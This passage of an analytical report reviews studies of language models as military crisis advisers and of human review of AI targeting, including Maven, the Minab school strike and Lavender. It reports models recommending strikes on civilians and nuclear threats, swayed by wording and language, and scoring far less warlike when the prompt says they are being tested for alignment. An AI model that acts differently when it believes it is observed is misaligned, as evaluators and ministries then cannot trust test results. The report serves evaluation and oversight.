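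All three models broke the rule, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. These rates appear to be the share of each model's 30 simulations with at least one civilian strike. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Each simulation involved 252 choices, so Llama's strikes on civilians made up about 1.4 per cent of them. Even so, a headquarters that received three or four plainly illegal recommendations out of 252 would have a serious problem.

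Drinkall also gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a bridge or power station, an expected number of civilian deaths. Each number was the mean of just three past attacks, giving 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, so the values are rough and meant for comparing models. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, which is still a good reason to test long conversations as well as single questions.

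### Comparing models with people

How often a model chooses force is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same crisis. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with MBA students at American universities. The study used four simulations, covering the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose an economic, a security and a political action in each round.

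In the first round, the models matched the students' choices between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation did not have, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each menu had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

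Solopova and colleagues may be right to conclude that models and people diverge as a crisis develops, but their printed prompt asks the models for both rounds at once. If they used it as printed, the models chose their second moves without knowing what had happened after the first, while the students had heard and discussed the results.

Judging by the number of human decisions, only one student group seems to have played each role, so we can't tell how often two groups would have agreed. A match of 54 per cent would be impressive if two groups agreed 55 per cent of the time, but poor if they agreed 90 per cent of the time. The students were also not experts, so this comparison cannot replace the one Lamparth and colleagues made with older models.

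The models most often justified their choices by citing stability and de-escalation, yet their actions became significantly more severe between the rounds. (The students' choices also became more severe.) A reviewer should score the action a model recommends and give much less weight to how peaceful the explanation sounds.

### The same question, different advice

Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies and from Scale AI, ran the largest of the recent tests. Scale AI also has the contract for the Thunderforge planning project. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the team asked eight models what a named country should do. Each model answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 answers in total.

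About half the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed country had to decide how far to escalate. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials could ask the same question, get opposite advice and each cite it to the minister. Officials could prevent this by asking each question several times and reporting how the answers varied. That would not make the advice safe. Gemini, the most consistent model in these crises, also recommended nuclear use most often.

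Claude never recommended nuclear use in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. A ministry that plans to ask a model about treaties therefore needs to test it on treaty questions as well as crisis scenarios.

#### Changing the country

Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical crises. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States.

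The difference between countries is not necessarily bias. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The difference may be useful to an analyst who wants to predict what North Korea will do. It is more worrying if a ministry wants advice for its own government and the model relies on a stereotype of that country.

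Drinkall tested regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, again without naming the countries. Leaving out the names separates the effect of the region from what a model has learned about particular governments. But each model played only ten simulations per region. If a model attacked civilians in three simulations in one region and seven in another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time even if region had no effect.

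#### Changing the wording

Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found much larger effects from changing the language. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, with 30 runs for each version. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

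Touchent then kept the prompt in English and added an instruction about which language to reason in. The launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent with an instruction to reason in English, and was 37 per cent with an instruction to reason in Japanese. Most users would probably regard such an instruction as harmless formatting.

Using Japanese does not reliably prevent launches, because five of the nine models launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every language. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians in the prompt, so the launch rates do not show what advice a ministry would get in normal use. The changes between versions are better evidence. An alliance whose staff work in several languages should test the model in each of them.

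### When the prompt mentions a test

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin set five forecasts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to low or high in all 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, then ten more times with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

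Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. If a ministry accepted only models that scored below 10, the average model would pass only with the extra sentence.

The sentence also changed which facts most affected the scores. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12, mainly because success and public support counted for less. The weight on civilian victims, relative to the spread of each model's scores, barely changed on average. A ministry therefore cannot correct a test score by adding 13 points, because the model weighs the facts differently.

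The phrase "human values" may have changed the models' answers by suggesting what to consider, so the experiment does not show that the models were hiding their real views from the examiner. Chupilkin acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of the words "tested", "alignment" and "human values".

A ministry could separate the effect of mentioning a test from the effect of asking the model to respect human values by adding two more versions, each with only one of these elements. The ministry should distrust its own test results if mentioning a test lowers the scores. If the request about values lowers them, the ministry may have found a useful instruction for everyday work.

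Test questions should look like ordinary work and go through the system that staff normally use. A model may still recognise that a crisis is invented, so officials should keep in mind that its advice could be less restrained in practice than in the test.

### When the model agrees with its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. No published experiment seems to have measured it in a military crisis, so the evidence comes from civilian decisions.

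*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that flattering answers made people trust the AI more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has more encouraging results. Its standard model was measurably sycophantic, but people who used it made less polarised choices on average, and more accurate ones where a right answer existed. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect on polarisation. According to the paper, the effects could be worse where a person's identity or ego is involved, as could easily be the case for a minister who has publicly promised to be tough.

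Suppose a general is 60 per cent sure that a blockade is the right choice. An adviser who endorses 70 per cent of right choices and 30 per cent of wrong ones endorses the blockade, so the general should now be 78 per cent sure. If the endorsement came instead from a sycophantic model that endorses 90 per cent of the general's right choices and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, the general should be only 63 per cent sure. A general who gives the model's endorsement as much weight as the adviser's will be overconfident, even though the model usually endorses right choices.

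### Objections to these experiments

The newer experiments answer some of the standard objections, but no single one answers them all.

| Experiment | Did it vary the wording? | The model's role | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkall | Region only | Runs a country | None |
| Payne | No, but it varied the scenario | Leader | None |
| Solopova and colleagues | No | Analyst who chooses for each side | MBA students |
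| Jensen and colleagues | Yes | Recommends an action | None |
| Touchent | Yes, including the language | Adviser | None |
| Chupilkin | One added sentence | Leader | None |

A game may not show how a language model would answer in a real crisis, because its answers may change when the prompt looks like a game. People may gamble more freely in a game because nobody will die, but a model has nothing to lose in either case. Touchent described the crisis as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. An official who asked directly might therefore get a refusal where Touchent got a launch in response to the game prompt. None of the newer designs settles whether game-like prompts change the answers, although a ministry can reduce the problem by using realistic documents.

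One objection is that the prompt produces the result. The leaders in Payne's study had profiles inspired by the Cold War, one of them with a high tolerance for risk. Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the three models behaved very differently with the same profiles. This shows that the prompts did not determine everything, but the profiles and the scoring may still have pushed all three models towards escalation. Jensen and colleagues, Touchent and Chupilkin give a better answer because they changed the prompt and measured the effect. Their results largely confirm the objection, but they also show how a ministry can test for this effect.

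Playing a leader is different from advising one. A good adviser sets out several options and says what is uncertain. Jensen and colleagues and Touchent at least ask models for advice, but the official in their tests cannot ask a follow-up question or disagree. Fixed answer choices also leave out much of what an adviser would normally say. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some of their questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. None of the six experiments gives a model the same crisis once as leader and once as adviser, which would be an easy and useful test.

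### A test a ministry could run

A ministry can run a useful test with its own staff in a few weeks. It should decide beforehand what results would rule the model out, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

1. Write about 20 scenarios based on crises the ministry expects to face. Keep them private, since developers may train later models on published ones. In a few of them, include a fact that rules out one of the options, such as a treaty, so that some answers are clearly wrong.
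2. Test the product that staff will use, with its standing instructions and the documents it can search. The same model may behave differently without them.
3. Ask each question in six versions: a neutral one, a reworded neutral one, one with a deadline, one in which the user favours force, one in which the user opposes it, and one that mentions a test.
4. Reverse the national roles. If the model advises country A to threaten B, put B in A's position and ask again. Officials should be able to explain any difference by something real, such as a treaty or a published doctrine.
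5. Run every version 20 times, with the menu in a new order each time. With 20 scenarios, six versions and two national roles, this gives 4,800 answers. Run the most dangerous scenarios at least 150 times each to look for rare advice, and ask some questions without a menu.
6. Give the same scenarios to two teams of experienced officers and diplomats who work separately and without the model. How often the teams agree with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the model.
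7. Repeat the test after every model update, and after any change to the standing instructions.

Software can count the menu choices. People should read a sample of the free-text answers and every answer that recommends something illegal or nuclear. Two people should classify each answer separately, because the answers are hard to classify. When two of the experts on Jensen's team matched 40 free-text proposals to the original menu, both linked the proposal to the model's usual answer in only 20 cases, and only one did in another 8.

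Suppose the test gives these invented results:

| Version | Answers recommending force |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% |
| Neutral, reworded | 23% |
| 48-hour deadline | 41% |
| User favours force | 52% |
| User opposes force | 12% |
| Prompt mentions a test | 8% |
| Human teams, neutral version | 25% |

A ministry that had run only the neutral version would probably approve this model, because its answers resemble those of the human teams. But the user's opinion moves the result by 40 points, so staff should not ask the model whether to use force. They might still ask it for the strongest arguments against each option, after testing how well it does that.

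The results also give the ministry a baseline for checking the next model update. If the neutral figure rises from 20 to 31 per cent, run-to-run variation is very unlikely to explain it, because each figure comes from 800 answers and the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. The ministry should then keep using the old version for crisis questions, or stop asking them, until it has run the whole test on the new one.

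## Reviewing a recommendation: what human checkers catch and miss

A reviewer can improve a machine's recommendation only by bringing something the machine lacked or misused, usually information from another source. Reviewers also need time to examine that information, the skill to interpret it, the authority to reject the recommendation, and good reason to think that doing so will not harm their careers.

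In September 1983, a satellite system reported to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, that the United States had launched five missiles. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported a false alarm. He was right, but by his own account his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log. An officer who heard about the reprimand might have been slower to contradict the computer.

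### Wrong advice and missing alarms

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, such as when a duty analyst never opens a satellite image of lorries because the software raised no alarm.

Ordinary review catches only errors in what the software reports. Suppose software searches a region containing 40 missile launchers and sends a reviewer 35 possible ones, but only 30 are real and the other 5 are fuel lorries. A perfect reviewer rejects the 5 lorries but never learns about the 10 launchers the software missed. To find those, someone would have to search places where the software found nothing.

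The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every wrong recommendation, so a catch rate means little without the share of correct recommendations the reviewer also rejected.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports what is probably the most direct test so far of how future officers respond to AI advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. The study compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

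Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave a recommendation, and the participant could switch answers. About half of the recommendations, chosen at random, were wrong. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

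The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). The published rates for rejecting correct advice were almost the same for cadets (44.4 per cent) and the public (45.1 per cent).

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of only the 870 trials with wrong AI advice, cadets followed that advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. These are the better figures for a ministry that wants to know what happens when its software errs.

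The figures of about 45 per cent are much harder to trust, because they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Kahn and colleagues describe them as trials in which the AI contradicted that answer, but the design would produce about 524 easier trials with AI advice of any kind for the cadets, almost exactly the 516 they analysed. If the AI was right in half of those, cadets kept their first answer in 229 of about 258 trials with correct advice. They had scored 77 per cent in practice, so in most of those trials their first answer was probably already right and they had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often cadets reject good advice.

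#### Why the cadets did better

The public's practice score was only 52 per cent, about what guessing would give. People who cannot do a task have little basis for rejecting advice about it, however sceptical they are of machines. The gap between the groups remains in the adjusted analysis, which allows for practice scores, but neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who followed wrong advice. So something about the cadets made them more resistant, but the data do not show that it was their AI training, and Kahn and colleagues leave the cause open.

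Real reviewers may well do worse than these cadets did. Every participant had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas Maven's users see an image that the machine has already labelled. The advice was also wrong half the time, and reviewers using a more accurate system would have fewer reminders that it can fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

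The experiment has other limits. The public did the task before ChatGPT appeared and the cadets did it afterwards. The cadets were students of about 22 who earned a small course bonus for taking part, and a colonel with 20 years' service might behave differently. No lives depended on the answers. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could not revise an answer after the AI gave no recommendation.

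### Experience, trust and human–AI teams

The 702 members of the public came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers worse before further training made them better. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about people who understand the technology well.

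Lushenko's 2025 study surveyed US officers, who are closer to the people who would use these systems. It was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented systems that differ in several features at once, so that the researcher can work out which features raise or lower trust. Kahn and colleagues summarise this study and an earlier one of cadets as showing that respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used and overseen. That is somewhat reassuring, but a survey of trust can't show whether the same officers would spot a wrong target when they are tired.

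In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that combined people with AI, mostly on civilian tasks. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide between options. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better.

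Human review improves accuracy only if the reviewer can tell when to override the software. If the software gets 90 of 100 cases right and a reviewer overrides it 15 times, correcting 5 errors but changing 10 right answers to wrong ones, the team gets 85 right.

This is a good argument against requiring human sign-off on every routine forecast, but a weaker one against review where one error can kill a hundred people, because an average score gives a misclassified truck the same weight as a misclassified school. In the older tests described earlier, human analysts also identified objects much more accurately than Maven, and combinations of humans and AI tend to do well when the humans are more accurate than the AI.

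### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two well-known military accidents show why advice to trust machines less, or to trust them more, is too simple.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had also not arrived, so the crew lacked much of the information available to other units. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the unit's system reported a ballistic missile.

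The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it. The panel counted nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,500 flights for every attack. Misclassifying even a tiny share of those flights could therefore produce as many false targets as real ones.

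The USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, saying the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry supports a somewhat narrower version. Aegis had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport, and linked it to the airliner. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and expected an air attack.

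A rule requiring crews to rely on the software would have saved the airliner if the *Vincennes* crew had followed the recorded data, but it would not have helped the Patriot crews, who already relied on theirs. Both needed a quick way to check the machine's conclusion against other evidence. The Patriot crews had too few outside sources, while the *Vincennes* crew had the right figures on their consoles but misread or ignored them under stress.

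### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, this was ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, count 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day. They also say that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts don't make clear how many of the targets the software proposed and how many it only helped staff to process.

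Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from talks with Palantir staff that the software can automate nearly every other step, so a person's role can be limited to approving the target.

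Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) about an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. One anecdote doesn't show how common this is, or whether any of those targets were wrong, but his behaviour is what one would expect from research on accurate automation.

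#### The school at Minab

The worst known error came on the first day, when two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The school was on land that was once part of a military compound.

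The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Officials who worked on it described it anonymously to reporters, and said that many small failures had contributed:

- **Old data.** The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but the note sat in a separate system, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.
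- **Little time.** Maven helped staff to finish in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier wars, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.
- **Missing specialists.** The Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.
- **Misplaced trust.** Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports.

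If the officials are right, the last of these is an error of omission, because staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance. But nobody has shown that Maven was checking for that problem. The West Point experiment measured only errors of commission, so it can't show how cadets would have done at Minab.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This may be correct under the contract. The database entry was wrong before Maven processed it, and people working without AI could have bombed the same building. But a tool can contribute to an accident without malfunctioning if it speeds up the work and its users believe it performs a check that it does not. Palantir later added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that users had needed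 one. A person familiar with the feature said that it had already found some anomalies.

The evidence for overreliance on AI is thinner than it looks, because five of the articles reporting it appear to trace back to one Bloomberg investigation. Hindustan Times, Zee News and The Free Press Journal all relay that investigation, and the Los Angeles Times article appears to be a version of it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relies on the Los Angeles Times and emphasises the missed note and the unconnected systems.

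Separate reporting supports the finding of outdated intelligence. In March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post account in which sources blamed a probable intelligence error on the target list. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This conflicts with commercial images from 2018, which already showed a football field and brightly painted structures there. The staff may have had older or poorer images than the newspaper thought, and only the full investigation could settle this.

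A preliminary US military review found in March 2026 that the United States was probably responsible for the strike. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That month the Pentagon still described the incident as under investigation, and the government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

### Lavender and the war in Gaza

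Israel's forces used a system called Lavender to search for suspected militants in Gaza, and another, Gospel, to recommend targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said earlier checks had found Lavender wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If both figures were accurate, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

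The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds of review was probably incorrect. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had agreed to accept.

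No official inquiry seems to have published Lavender's error rate or review times, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. But pointing to commanders' choices hardly defends the review. If a commander decides that 90 per cent confidence is enough, reviewers who follow the rule will pass names at that threshold, and about one in ten of those will be wrong, however long the reviewers spend on each.

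### The load on a reviewer

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations an hour and 20 people review them. Each person must review 50 an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, they stop 30 errors and miss 20 every hour.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1,000 recommendations an hour | A US Army goal that later reports turned into a capability |
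| 20 reviewers | The rough size of one Army targeting cell, assumed here to do nothing but review |
| 5% wrong | Assumed |
| 60% of errors caught | Assumed |

The figure of 1,000 seems to come from Probasco's 2024 study of the 18th Airborne Corps. She wrote that Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* called this the ultimate goal. In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran part of Maven, still described it as a vision, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). By March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* was reporting second-hand that Whitworth said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

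So a hope about human decisions had become a claim about what software produces. Maven may have reached that rate by then, but none of these sources gives a measurement. The first day of the Iran war averaged about 42 targets an hour. Twenty people reviewing around the clock would have had nearly 29 minutes for each target. At Manson's figure of 5,000 targets a day, they would have just under six minutes. Nobody has reported how many people reviewed targets on the first day of the war.

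The assumed error rate could also be far off. Air Force Times reports Pentagon data in which Maven's accuracy at identifying objects fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A misidentified object may not lead to a wrong recommendation, because other data or other people may rule it out first. But if 40 per cent of recommendations were wrong and reviewers still caught 60 per cent of them, 160 errors an hour would get through.

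Reviewers also reject good recommendations. If they reject 10 per cent of the 950 correct ones, they lose 95 good recommendations an hour to stop 30 bad ones. Review cuts the share of errors among approved recommendations from 5 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Whether that reduction justifies losing the 95 depends on what the software is recommending, such as air strikes or lorry routes.

Which errors reviewers miss matters more than the overall figure of 60 per cent. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors are visible on the screen, such as a bus labelled as a missile launcher, and the other 20 come from old database entries. Reviewers who catch every visible error and none of the others score 60 per cent. Even with an hour for each item, they could not catch the other 20 without checking another source. Minab seems to have been an error of the second kind.

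Independent sources may become harder to find. Whitworth also said that by June 2026 Maven would send commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence. A reviewer who checks a recommendation against that intelligence may be comparing two outputs from the same data.

### Ways to improve review

Reviewers can be given more time, better tools or better practice, but each has a drawback. Time is the easiest to analyse. Suppose that a proper check takes six minutes, includes a second source and catches 90 per cent of errors. The same 20 reviewers can then complete 200 checks an hour.

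| How 20 people review 1,000 recommendations | Errors that pass | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds for each | 20 | 1 hour |
| Six minutes for each | 5 | 5 hours |
| Six minutes for a random 200, none for the rest | 41 | 1 hour |
| Six minutes for the 200 riskiest, if these contain 60% of the errors | 23 | 1 hour |

Thoroughly checking a random fifth of items stops the fewest errors, because most errors never reach a reviewer. Checking the risky items stops many more, but only if somebody can identify them beforehand. Some errors also matter more than others, which a simple count ignores, so a ministry might reasonably spend the full six minutes on every target near homes or schools and accept more mistakes elsewhere.

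#### Judging before seeing the advice

Reviewers can write down their own answer before they see the software's recommendation, just as planners can sketch a plan before they see its options. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods, such as making people wait for the advice, in a task about choosing meal ingredients. The methods reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti also favour designs that make people verify the answer independently, and warn that some explanations can increase misplaced trust.

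Twenty reviewers have 1,200 minutes between them each hour, and an extra minute on every item would use 1,000 of those. Spending the extra minute on only one item in ten would use 100, and would still show how often people and software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

#### Planting known errors

Airport security software already adds an occasional picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This keeps screeners searching for things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

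This matters more as software improves. If the error rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent but reviewers grew bored and caught only 30 per cent of errors, 7 errors would pass each hour. That is fewer than the earlier 20, but well above the 4 that a commander would expect from the old catch rate.

Planting 20 errors an hour would take up 24 minutes of review time in total. After 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 60 per cent could still be off by about 10 percentage points either way. The serious danger is that a planted target reaches a weapon, so armed forces should probably use this method only in exercises or on copies of past recommendations.

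#### Showing the software's record

In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The label had no connection with accuracy, since half of all advice was wrong under either description. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, which it would be in ordinary life. The result shows that cadets respond to labels, so a ministry should make sure its labels are true.

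A reviewer looking at a cloudy image needs the system's accuracy record for cloudy images, not just a general accuracy figure. Compiling that record means finding out what each object really was, which is slow and sometimes impossible. Showing people the AI's confidence has also had disappointing results elsewhere, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect on how well human–AI teams performed.

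#### Checking samples afterwards

Random checks can show how many errors there are, though they stop few directly. In the worked example, an auditor would need to check about 860 approved items to measure their 2.3 per cent error rate to within one percentage point. At six minutes each, that would take 86 hours.

The 18th Airborne Corps has checked its algorithms every 90 days, in an exercise it also named "1,000 decisions an hour". In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, Brigadier General John Cogbill describes staff standing over analysts while the software labels something a tank and the analyst agrees. He said results improved each time, but he gave the system a "C". Regular testing like this is much better than none, but it would be stronger if the analyst named the object before the software did, and if someone also looked for tanks the software had missed.

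#### Keeping people in practice

Reviewers who always work with software may lose the skill they need to check its recommendations. The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 study of Polish doctors, who found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational and involved 19 doctors, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. There seems to be no comparable evidence for targeting staff.

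Regular sessions without the software would be a sensible precaution. One four-hour session a month takes about 2.5 per cent of a full-time analyst's hours, and the results would show whether skills are declining.

#### Slowing down

No trial has measured how many targeting errors a slower tempo prevents. Going by the officials' account of Minab, more time would probably have helped if staff had used it to consult other records. The risk of delay depends on the target. A missile launcher may drive away within ten minutes, and a long review could let it fire.

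The site at Minab was a fixed target that had been in the database for years, so staff could have rechecked it before the war without slowing any strikes. Three sources told CNN that officials had instead bypassed repeated warnings to reverify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). At an hour per target, 25 analysts could recheck 1,000 fixed targets in one working week.

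## Adding the political and social context that data leave out

A reviewer can use a recent photograph to check a target, but not to find out whether a provincial governor has secretly agreed to surrender. People often cite such gaps as the reason defence analysis needs human judgement. In *Artificial intelligence in the defence context*, Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal, says current AI cannot assess domestic politics, alliance relationships or an adversary's will to endure. He may be right, but he offers no evidence, and his argument combines three claims that need to be tested separately.

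- **Missing facts.** The data leave out things that matter, such as private intentions, local loyalties and what an act will signal to an ally.
- **Reactions.** Patterns in past data can change because people respond to the policy.
- **Values and authority.** Some questions concern what a country should risk and who may decide, and no forecast can settle them.

A US programme from the Vietnam War provides evidence on all three.

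### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The United States was fighting communist insurgents, the Viet Cong, who lived among South Vietnam's villagers, so a front line on a map could not show who was winning. In January 1967, at McNamara's request, American officials in Saigon started the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) to measure pacification, the South Vietnamese government's progress in winning control of the countryside.

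Every month, the American adviser in each district graded its hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as Viet Cong attacks and the hamlet's defences, and nine concerned development, such as schools, clinics and public works. Provincial staff reviewed the forms, and a computer in Saigon processed them. The system covered 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets, and defence leaders received its results as one "overall pacification number", according to *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how US forces have measured progress in war.

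A hamlet's overall grade was the average of its security and development scores, with an A worth 5 points and an E worth 1, so a good school and clinic could make a dangerous hamlet count as secure. A hamlet with a D (2 points) on every security indicator and a B (4 points) on every development indicator would average 3, which is a C, and officials counted A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure".

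#### How well the ratings matched other people's

The Army hired a research company to check the advisers' work. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) questioned advisers in 40 districts, in fieldwork that began in August 1967. Students from Saigon interviewed 543 villagers and 66 officials in 106 hamlets, and the researchers turned the answers into grades to compare with the advisers'. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

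| Advisers' ratings compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Villagers, overall | 0.07 |
| Hamlet chiefs, overall | 0.35 |
| Hamlet chiefs, security only | 0.53 |
| Hamlet chiefs, development only | 0.30 |
| Researchers, security only | 0.53 |
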